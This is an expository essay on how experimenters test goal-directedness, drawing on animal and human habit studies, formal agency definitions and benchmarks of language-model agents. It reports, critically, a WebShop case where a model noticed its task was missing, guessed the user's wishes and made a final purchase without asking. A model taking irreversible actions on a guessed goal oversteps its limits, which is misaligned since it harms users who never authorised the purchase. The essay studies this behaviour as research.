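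More training does not always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 sessions of pressing for alcohol still pressed less when they had drunk some beforehand. Their reward depended on the number of presses, and Manusky and colleagues note that such schedules keep behaviour goal-directed for longer than schedules based on time. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats became insensitive to devaluation within a few sessions when the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial.

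### Five failures to create a habit in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of training in people. Their participants pressed keys for snacks, then filled up on one of them. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing for it. The study had only 31 participants.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce such habits, the last two of them close copies of the snack experiment.

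| What people did | Number of people | How one result lost its value | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | Experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | Experimenter removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys for coins, under time pressure in the test | 43 | Screen showed that some coins would now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
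| Pressed keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | Participant ate one snack until full | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Pressed keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | Participant ate one snack until full | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the result that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, pedal presses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. More training did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest to showing a reliable effect of training (*p* = 0.062), but the people with 96 trials adjusted, if anything, better than those with 48.

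De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits in these tasks but override them. The test measures only how much responding remains, which depends on both how strong the habit is and how well the person controls it. Someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or weak control. This is a serious problem for psychologists who use the test to measure habit, for example in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It matters less for operational agency, which concerns whether the action follows the goal, so a person who resists an old habit still passes.

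### When the old goal survives

Two later teams repeated the snack experiment and also found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants hardly changed their responses after filling up on a snack. Both teams concluded that a single day of the task was enough to create habits.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they would not have to eat their winnings right away, so some might have been collecting food for later. Others might have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed because they were bored. All of them would look habitual while pursuing a goal that the experimenters thought they had removed.

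The researchers therefore replaced snacks with money. During training, pictures of gold bars and diamonds added equally to each participant's payment. Then a message announced that from now on one of them would reduce it. For each of 107 people, the researchers compared the change in key presses for the two rewards:

adaptation = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before).

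Someone who pressed four times a second for both before the announcement, and afterward four times a second for diamonds and once for gold, would score 0 − (−3) = 3. A score near zero would mean the announcement made no difference. A statistical procedure sorted the participants into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 also scored above zero. Strong adjustment was more common after three days of training (40 of 52 people) than after one day (31 of 55), the opposite of what a habit theory predicts.

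Before the test, participants had rated how pleasant they found each reward. The larger the gap between their ratings, the more they adjusted their pressing, although the correlation was modest (*ρ* = 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the two earlier teams' data and found weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, between the drop in a snack's pleasantness and the change in pressing. The drop in how hungry people felt did not predict the change in pressing.

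This makes weak devaluation a plausible explanation for much of the apparent habit, but not all of it. The researchers had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but two groups fitted the data better. The analyses of the ratings were exploratory. Inattention could produce both muddled ratings and unchanged pressing. The threat of losing money could also make people suppress a real habit that they would still show if the reward were food and they were full.

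Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which the effect of devaluing a reward depended on whether participants had to consume it. Participants pressed keys to win two lemonades, and a symbol associated with one of them normally made people press more for that one. The experimenters then made that lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink their winnings after each round, the symbol no longer increased their pressing. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect in the first round but regained it in the second. The lemonade tasted equally bad in both cases, but people who did not have to drink it had less reason to avoid winning it.

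To interpret unchanged behaviour, an experimenter needs separate evidence that the goal really changed. Experimenters can ask people to rate pleasantness, and can measure how much rats and mice eat or drink.

### Removing the task from a prompt

The goal of a language-model agent is usually text in its prompt. An experimenter can delete or rewrite that text, leave all other text unchanged, and run the model again from the same point. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried deletion and rewriting on different sets of models.

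The removal test replaced every copy of the task with the string "xxxx". The prompt kept the agent's earlier actions, their results and the current observation, but omitted its earlier reasoning, because that might have revealed the task. The prompt allowed the model to reply with either one action or one question for the user.

The researchers took 400 moments from recorded runs in three simulated environments. In ALFWorld the agent moves objects around a house, in ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments, and in WebShop it buys products online. Each model replied ten times at each moment. The table gives the percentage of replies in which it acted without asking about the task.

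| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, was much more likely to act when the context suggested a next step. For example, the next step is obvious when an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, but not when it has only picked up the phone. In ALFWorld the model acted in 99.7% of replies when there was an obvious step and in 28.9% when there was not. In ScienceWorld the figures were 60.2% and 1.8%. The gap was smaller in WebShop, where the model acted in 100% of replies when the step was obvious and in 89.2% when it still had product options to choose.

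The overall percentages therefore depend on which moments the researchers sampled. In ALFWorld, 104 of the 150 moments suggested a next step, 35 did not, and the rest were unclear. If the first two counts had been swapped, GPT-5.6-Sol's overall percentage would have been about 49% instead of 81.3%.

### Whether acting without a task is a reasonable guess

A sensible person might also carry on without instructions. The recorded actions came from an agent working on a real task, so they are evidence of what the task was. If someone has fetched a book and carried it to a shelf, the book probably belongs on the shelf. Some actions, such as looking around a room, are useful whatever the task is, and others are easy to undo.

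In one WebShop example, the last recorded action before Qwen3.5-Plus's reply had selected grey on a page selling curtains. The model detected that the goal was missing, inferred that the user must want grey ("otherwise why click it?") and bought the curtains. The inference about the colour was reasonable. But the purchase was final and a question to the user would have taken very little time, so buying was a poor decision even if grey was the most likely answer.

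Many replies had this pattern. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that the requirements were missing. GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues used as a grader, judged that all 920 depended on those missing details. In ScienceWorld, about 39% of the same model's actions that came with an acknowledgement were more defensible, because they gathered information or would have suited several possible goals. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely acknowledged that anything was missing, but it also returned very little reasoning (typically about 100 characters, against DeepSeek's 3,000), so it may still have noticed the gap.

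Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks with damaged descriptions, which showed when an agent could succeed by guessing. In ALFWorld they cut descriptions down to keywords, so an instruction to put a kettle on a shelf became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question and still completed 90.0% of the tasks, compared with 94.7% with the full descriptions. In ScienceWorld they removed details that nobody could guess. For instance, one rule told the agent to choose a red box for a result above 150°C and a green box for a result below it, and the damaged version left out the colours. GPT-5.6-Sol's success fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, although a relevant question would have restored the original task. It never asked one in 59 of the 62 tasks that it completed with the full description but failed with the damaged one.

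Acting on incomplete instructions was thus a good policy in one environment and a bad one in another. The removal test shows that these models can act without a readable task, but not that they would ignore a task if they had one. An agent that works out its goal from its own past actions will keep acting after the task is removed, and so will a system that merely continues familiar sequences.

### Replacing the task

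Replacing the goal helps show whether a system was inferring its goal from the history or just continuing a familiar sequence. The experimenter keeps the misleading history but adds a complete new task that makes the expected next action wrong. An agent that was inferring its goal can now read it in the new task and should change course, while a system that continues familiar sequences should act as it did before.

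Liu and colleagues ran this test on seven open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and did not include GPT-5.6-Sol. They fine-tuned each model separately for each environment, training it to reproduce recorded actions from tasks with complete descriptions. Then they took 458 recorded moments and swapped in a new task at each one. If the recorded action was to select blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They replayed each environment to check that the new task was still achievable from that point. They also excluded any action that suited both tasks, for the same reason that turning the thermostat from 20 to 21 tests nothing. The measure is

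persistence = replies that repeat the old action / all replies.

Before fine-tuning, persistence ranged from 0% to 10%. After 800 training steps, it ranged from 6.6% to 55.0%, and it had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The highest persistence was Ministral-8B's in ALFWorld, which rose from 6.0% to 55.0%.

A model can have low persistence without following the new task. A reply that contains no valid action also counts as a non-match, so a model that has not yet learned the answer format will have low persistence. This could explain some of the rise in persistence after training, but probably not all of it, because persistence also rose between step 20 and step 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations, and the models had probably learned much of the format by step 20.

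Persistence is easier to interpret if we also know how often the model takes the recorded action under the original task. If that rate is 90%, a persistence of 15% means that the new task nearly always changes the model's behaviour, but if it is 20%, the new task has hardly any effect. Subtracting persistence from the rate under the original task would give a better measure of how much the goal matters.

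### The phone and the safe

Liu and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models persisted because they had lost track of the new task by the time they chose an action. They collected runs in which GPT-5.4 began every reply by restating the task, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Persistence still increased between step 20 and step 800 in all three environments.

In one ALFWorld case, the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The agent was standing at a drawer, holding the first phone. The model correctly restated the new task, then put the phone in the drawer, as in the old recording. A replay confirmed that the agent could have completed the new task by going to the safe, opening it, putting the first phone inside, and fetching the second from a shelf.

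The model restated the new task accurately, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had failed to read the task. But its action went against its own description, so a model's words are limited evidence that its goal has changed. In the money experiment, people's ratings gave some indication of their behavior, since those who rated the devalued reward as less pleasant tended to press less for it.

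However, an agent that misplaces the phone has not yet failed the task, because it could take the phone out of the drawer on the next turn. Persistence measures only whether the next action changes, so it doesn't show whether the agent would eventually have reached the new goal.

### Why training can weaken the effect of a goal

In a recorded run, the agent's past actions often make its next action easy to predict. A model can learn to predict a purchase by checking the product against the task, or by relying on the pattern that a purchase usually follows once the agent has selected every option. Both methods predict the recording equally well, so training on recordings doesn't particularly favor checking the task.

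Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the prompt contributes when a model processes each new word. During fine-tuning, the average weight on the words of the task fell and the weight on the current observation rose. This fits the explanation but can't establish it, because later words in the prompt can carry information about the task, and a model could use that information without attending to the task directly.

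Their attempt at a remedy is better evidence, because it changes the training itself. They measured how improbable the model found the same recorded reply under the original task and under a similar but different task. With *L* for this prediction cost, the ratio is

*ρ* = *L*(reply | different task) / *L*(reply | original task).

A high ratio means that the reply fits the original task much better than the different one. The new method penalises the model whenever *ρ* falls below its value at the start of training, *ρ*₀:

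penalty = max(0, log *ρ*₀ − log *ρ*).

Suppose the losses are 1.5 and 1.0 before training, so that *ρ*₀ = 1.5. Ordinary fine-tuning might reduce them to 0.22 and 0.20. The model now predicts the recording far better, but *ρ* has fallen to 1.1, so the task makes less difference than before. The penalty is then log 1.5 − log 1.1, or about 0.31.

With the penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often when the task changed. It also completed more tasks of kinds not included in its training, averaging 47.6% compared with 42.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers used random tasks for the comparison instead of similar ones, success stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that a recorded reply may already be so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model learns little from the comparison.

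Reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitating recordings, made the problem worse in Qwen3-4B, raising persistence in WebShop from 10.0% to 34.8%. A version of the penalty adapted to reinforcement learning reduced the final figure to 28.4%.

More practice made a change of goal less effective in these models, as it did in the overtrained mice. The resemblance is only in behaviour, and de Wit and colleagues could not produce the same effect in people.

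### Goals that shift during a conversation

People often change their minds while an agent is working for them. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing recent transactions and then disputing one. The agent never sees the list, so it has to notice each change of goal from the customer's messages.

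The benchmark counts the turns from a change of goal until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events come at turns 12, 13 and 15, the delays are 2, 3 and 5 turns. Rana and colleagues call a change "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and does not hand the customer over to a human, even if the agent never achieves the new goal.

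A separate success score gives partial credit, with 45% for taking the right actions, 30% for behaving as the task requires and 25% for giving the customer the right information. Another measure covers redundant tool calls, such as looking up the same order twice within three turns. The table gives the results, in percent, on the newly written airline and retail tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Changes acknowledged | Success score | Redundant calls |
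|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2 | 59.5 | 13.5 |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2 | 69.9 | 24.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 40.0 | 14.5 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0 | 50.7 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5 | 79.6 | 65.4 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5 | 51.3 | 66.5 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now. They still show that acknowledging more changes doesn't always go with a higher success score. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged more changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had a lower success score. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored about the same. The redundancy figures may include necessary calls, because the measure also counts more than two calls to the same tool as redundant, and a customer with three orders may need three lookups.

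The simulated customers often announced their changes of goal, which made the changes easier to notice than many that real customers make. Each conversation also took its own course, so a low score could be due to a hard second goal or to the agent's failure to switch to it. Copying a conversation just before the change would give a cleaner comparison. The customer would continue with the old goal in one copy and ask for something new in the other. Both copies of the agent would have the same history and tools, so if their next actions differed by more than repeated runs of a single copy do, the new request would be the reason.

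## Changing what the system's actions do

An experimenter can also leave the goal alone and change what an action leads to. A flight agent's "book" command might start reserving seats without paying for them, or a lever that used to bring food might start delaying it. The command or lever still works, unlike a broken tool, but it has a different effect. A system that acts to get results should change what it does once it has had a chance to learn the new effect.

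Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a formal definition on this idea in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not grow if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. Because of some ice, it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

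*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

In an ordinary causal diagram of this, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice (*D*) to its position (*X*), and another runs from its position to whether it gets the cheese (*U*). The diagram would look the same for a clockwork mouse that always turned right.

Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for *X* is *p*, which describes the ice. For *U* it is *q*, which describes where the cheese tends to be, and for *D* it is the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the left on a single trial changes only *X*, and the mouse can't prepare for it. Changing *p* for all trials lets the mouse learn about the new ice and revise its rule.

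The experimenter first changes *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 and leaves *q* at 0.9. The mouse now usually slips the wrong way, so choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance of the cheese. If it learns to choose left, the experimenter draws an arrow from *p* to the decision rule. The experimenter then restores *p* and changes *q* to 0.1. This should also make the mouse switch to left, and if it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from *q* to the decision rule. The experimenter would draw neither arrow for the clockwork mouse.

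The mouse might still care about its position for its own sake. To test this, the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, and then changes *p* again. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a way to the cheese. The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds to *q* because of what its choice leads to. To do this, the experimenter makes the mouse land in a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in *q*. If both tests give these results, the experimenter can label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the mouse's goal.

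A change may be too small to test whether the system re-plans, like turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 21. If *p* fell only from 0.75 to 0.6, choosing right would still be better (0.58 against 0.42), so re-planning wouldn't change the choice.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must find the best rule after every change, and must never switch between equally good rules for no reason. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the diagram. If it left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

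### A thermostat with its wires swapped

Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that a thermostat's signal for heat runs the cooler and its signal for cooling runs the boiler. With the dial at 20 and the room at 19, the thermostat signals for heat. The cooler starts, and the room gets colder until the cooler can cool it no further. The thermostat keeps signalling for heat throughout.

In the earlier worked example (*g* = 99 and *d* = 10, with the output moving a hundredth of the way at each step), the swap changes *k* from 1 to −1. Before the swap, the error shrank from 10 to 0.1 in one step. After it, the error grows from 10 to 19.9 and then to 39.5, which engineers call positive feedback.

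The thermostat passed the open-window test but fails this one, and Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. However, its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent under the definition. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy is frozen and won't adapt, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different one.

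Kenton and colleagues defend this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. They use a content recommender to show why this can matter. Its developers might train it to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, hoping to remove any incentive to shift people's opinions. But if they fitted that model to past users' clicks, a change in how recommendations sway people would change the predictions and, after retraining, the recommendations. The recommender and its training process together would therefore count, by this test, as influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even if the recommender never adapts while people are using it.

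The drawback is that if we draw the system's boundary widely enough, we can credit almost anything with its maker's flexibility. For example, if a plumber had picked the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass the test.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on how a system was made. They ask whether someone could consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about some hidden situation. The beliefs don't have to be true, but they must change with each input as Bayes' rule requires, and each output must be the best action for some goal, given those beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of the problem of choosing actions when the situation is partly hidden.

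Under this definition, swapping the wires outside a thermostat can't change whether it counts as an agent. If it was an agent before, it still is, but it now has a false belief about what its signals do. This keeps agency separate from being right about the world, but it also means that changing what a system's actions do can't count for or against its agency. Applying the definition requires knowing exactly how the machine works internally, and the definition excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

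A test of operational agency has to specify what belongs to the system and how long it has to adapt. A thermostat alone would never correct the swapped wires, but a system that includes the thermostat and a repair service might correct them within hours. A language-model agent is less clear-cut, because its weights stay fixed while it runs but the results it has seen become part of its input. After reading a few confirmations that mention only a reservation, it might start adding a payment step. A closed-loop test measures this change in behaviour from one booking to the next, even though the function from the agent's whole history to its next action stays the same.

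### Chicks in a looking-glass world

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reversed the effect of walking for hungry chicks. Each of 40 young chicks stood in a straight alley with a food cup. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick.

For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so walking towards it widened the gap. A chick 20 centimetres from the cup could reach it only by walking 20 centimetres away from it, as the cup then travelled 40 centimetres and caught up. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick that started 20 centimetres away had to walk 40 centimetres towards it. Hershberger also varied whether the cup moved alone or with all the chick's visible surroundings. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to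 reach the food in each trial.

| What moved | How far it moved | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | Half as far as the chick | 99% |
| Cup alone | Twice as far as the chick | 35% |
| All visible surroundings | Half as far as the chick | 94% |
| All visible surroundings | Twice as far as the chick | 22% |

Hershberger then switched off the motor and gave every chick ten normal trials. All four groups succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks with reversed cups could walk well and still wanted the food.

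The chicks whose cup moved half as far show that an unfamiliar moving cup was not the problem. Changing only the size of an action's effect tests little, because a feedback loop handles it with no new rule, and the chick keeps walking until it arrives. When the direction of the effect is reversed, the old rule of walking toward the cup fails.

Hershberger took the result as support for Powers's view of behaviour, in which a chick selects what to approach and a feedback loop controls its legs. The chicks had walked very little before the experiment, so the direction of that loop presumably came mostly from evolution, in a world where walking towards food brings it closer.

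Chick No. 3, whose entire surroundings moved, did much better than this account suggests. It learned to sidestep with its head up, looking at the wall above the cup. The chick lowered its head and ate when a piece of glittery tape above the cup came level with it. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. Hershberger concluded that the chick had reorganised its task and not itself. Even so, it found a new way to get the food, which a miswired thermostat cannot do.

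The chicks whose cup moved alone improved at first and then got worse. They learned to walk to the spot where the cup would meet them, which had its own piece of tape, but with more practice they began to turn towards the cup too early and drove it away. Success on an early trial would therefore have been a poor guide to what they had learned. The failures also don't show that chicks could never adapt. Hershberger accepted that Powers's theory allowed for a slow reorganisation that might eventually have reversed the loop, although he saw no sign of it in 100 trials.

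### Making the action unnecessary

In contingency degradation, an action keeps its result but stops being needed for it. Psychologists measure the contingency between an action and a reward as

Δ*P* = Pr(reward | action) − Pr(reward | no action).

Suppose a rat gets water in 10% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and in none of the others. Δ*P*, the difference between these two probabilities, is then 0.1. If the experimenter also starts to deliver water in 10% of the seconds without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero. Water still follows a press as often as before, so a rat that repeats actions that water tends to follow should keep pressing. But a rat that presses to get more water should stop, because pressing no longer increases the amount it gets.

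In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) set both probabilities second by second for 57 rats, so that a rat's pressing rate would not change them. Animals usually perform the action less after degradation, according to Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*.

An animal might also press less because the free rewards have filled it up. *Controlling one's world*, a study of primates, controlled for this by giving free juice in two sessions. In one, the free juice was the same as the juice the animals were earning, which weakened the contingency and made responding less necessary. In the other, it was a different juice, so the animals still had to respond to get the one they were earning.

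Not all animals respond to degradation. In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior*, 17 rats of a comparison strain pressed less on a lever with a degraded contingency than on one with an intact contingency (*p* = 0.001). Another 11, from a strain that researchers use as a model of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, showed no reliable difference (*p* = 0.35). In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the rats ignored degradation as well as devaluation. Such animals may not have learned that the reward was now free, or they may have learned it and pressed anyway.

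### Why some people kept pressing

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) hoped that degradation would reveal habits that devaluation tests had not reliably shown. Human participants saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second to win coins. During training, pressing won coins 60% of the time and not pressing never won any, so Δ*P* was 0.6. In the test, pressing still won 60% of the time but not pressing won 90% of the time, so Δ*P* was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could expect 72 wins, compared with 108 for someone who never pressed.

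Each participant practised one response about four times as much as another over three days. The table gives average presses per second before and after the change.

| Experiment | People | Less-practised response | More-practised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.88 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.38 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.92 → 0.62 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91 → 0.38 | 0.91 → 0.40 |

Pressing fell in every case, and extra practice made no reliable difference. In the first experiment, people tested first on the more-practised response seemed slightly more persistent (*p* = 0.062), but this effect did not appear in the third experiment (*p* = 0.38), which Molinero and colleagues had made large enough to detect it.

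They concluded that the procedure is not a valid way to study how people form habits. As with devaluation, people may have overridden their habits, since refraining from a key press is easy. In other experiments, practised responses interfered with people's choices when they had only about half a second to respond. The results are more encouraging as a test of operational agency, because on average people stopped making many of the responses that were no longer rewarded, even though nobody had announced the change.

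Some participants kept pressing. After each block, everyone rated how much their presses had caused or prevented the coins, and those who persisted tended to believe that pressing still helped. Molinero and colleagues argue that these people kept pursuing their goal because of a false belief rather than acting from habit.

The design made that belief easy to keep, because someone who pressed every second would still win 60% of the time, as in training, and would see no sign of the change. They had to stop pressing to discover that not pressing now worked better. In a closed loop, a system's own actions can keep it from seeing evidence that it should act differently, so an experimenter should check whether the system ever observed the change.

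Some earlier studies lowered the contingency but kept it positive. If the contingency, Δ*P*, falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing carries no penalty, pressing every second is still the best policy. Molinero and colleagues raise this objection to a study that found excessive habits in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, because the patients' extra pressing occurred mostly when the contingency was low but still positive.

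### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

A system might adapt to one change by luck, or because its makers prepared it for that change. But Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that can adapt well to a very large range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policy alone.

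The proof looks for the points at which the best action changes. Suppose someone scores 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to carry it when the chance of rain is above 50%. An experimenter with control of the weather announces that she will make it rain with probability *m* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is *r*, the total chance is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*. Should the person start carrying the umbrella when *m* reaches 0.375, then

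0.375 + 0.625*r* = 0.5, so *r* = 0.2.

The person never stated a forecast, but the switch shows that their policy fits a 20% chance of rain. The experimenter can then hold the air pressure low and repeat the procedure. A switch at a different value of *m* would show that the policy also accounts for the effect of pressure on rain. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition as working backwards in this way, from the causes of the score to the causes of those causes.

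Richens and Everitt's theorem covers agents whose regret, the gap between their score and the best possible score, is at most *δ*. When *δ* is zero, the agent's policies determine the exact causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences the score. When *δ* is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for each change.

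The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent performs well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which fix or shift a variable without reference to the others. These must cover all the relevant variables in the environment, including ones the agent can't observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows how the agent's results are scored.
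- The best action depends on how the environment behaves, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain.

The theorem also leaves out rare, finely balanced environments in which a variable makes no difference to the expected score.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that this and related theorems give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment. Without the label, an agent would have to work out what had changed from its own experience and remember it. Richens and Everitt anticipated this objection, arguing that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one and so requires at least the same knowledge. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent which adapts when told about a change would notice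 the change by itself.

### What a few changes can show

A practical test might use three or four changes, and the theorem does not apply to a system that has passed so few. A table with four entries could pass a four-change test. In the umbrella example, if the person leaves the umbrella at home when *m* = 0 and carries it when *m* = 1, we learn only that *r* is at most 0.5. If we also find that they switch somewhere between *m* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.4, we can narrow *r* to between about 0.17 and 0.29. Richens and Everitt expect that some causal knowledge can be recovered from agents that adapt to a smaller set of changes, but they do not prove how much.

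The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes thermostats, chicks and most other systems in a closed loop. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) dropped this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also let actions affect the environment, but varied the agent's goals instead of intervening on its surroundings. They offer the agent a choice between two goals, and its first action reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its success rate is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability *P* that an action has a given result is at most

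√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *P* = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* = 51. When *n* = 2, the bound is about 0.71, which gives almost no information about *P*. They prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action.

This theorem assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent has learned what its actions currently do. A household robot could have an accurate model of how the heating responds to each switch and still keep pressing the wrong switch after someone had swapped the wires.

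## Breaking tools and falsifying observations to test error detection

The household robot would have to detect that the heating had not responded as expected before it could stop pressing the wrong switch. Experimenters test for this ability by breaking something a system relies on, or giving it a false observation, and then looking for signs that it has detected the problem.

To detect an error, a system has to compare what it observes with what it expected. If a banking agent sees a balance of $1,000 and transfers $200 out, it should expect a balance of $800. If the balance tool still returns $1,000, the agent can detect the error. But if the tool returns a false balance for an account the agent has never seen, the agent has nothing to compare it with. Missing that error is not evidence that the agent is poor at detecting errors, so the experimenter has to check that the agent had access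 to evidence of the fault.

A loud fault produces an error message, such as a notice that a service is unavailable. Other software has already found the problem, so the agent only has to read the message. A silent fault returns a plausible but wrong result, and the agent has to detect the error itself by comparing the result with what it expected.

Experimenters cannot observe this comparison directly, so they rely on other signs. When the flight agent's checkout price does not match its outdated search, the agent might say that the price has changed, check by running the search again, or change its next action by choosing another airline. All of these signs can mislead. An agent can notice a problem and say nothing. It may run the same check after every result, so checking is evidence of detection only if it becomes more common after a fault. Language-model agents also often vary their actions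 when nothing is wrong.

### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside its nest, it stretches out its neck and rolls the egg back with the underside of its beak, moving the beak from side to side to keep the egg on course. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described this in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). If someone takes the egg away after the goose has started, the goose still draws its head back to the nest as if the egg were there. Biologists came to call this kind of movement, which runs to its end once triggered, a fixed action pattern.

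On that reading, the goose does not respond to the egg's absence while it is pulling. But a feedback loop can also continue for a while after it loses the thing it controls. In *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration that refers to Marken's work, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until the program suddenly disconnects the mouse from the cursor. People keep making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target, and so does a simulated controller. In the goose, the controlled variable would be the pressure of the egg against its beak.

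The completed movement therefore fits both explanations, and an experimenter would need to measure the force and speed of the pull. A goose that was controlling pressure would sense a large error when the egg disappeared, so it should, if anything, pull harder, whereas a fixed pattern should continue at its usual speed. The experimenter should also record the side-to-side steering of the beak separately, because a goose that stops steering but still pulls its neck in has responded to the loss in one part of the movement.

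If the egg rolls away during the movement, the goose returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside and starts again. It seems to detect the failure when it looks, after the movement is over, so a test that stopped at the end of the first pull would not record it.

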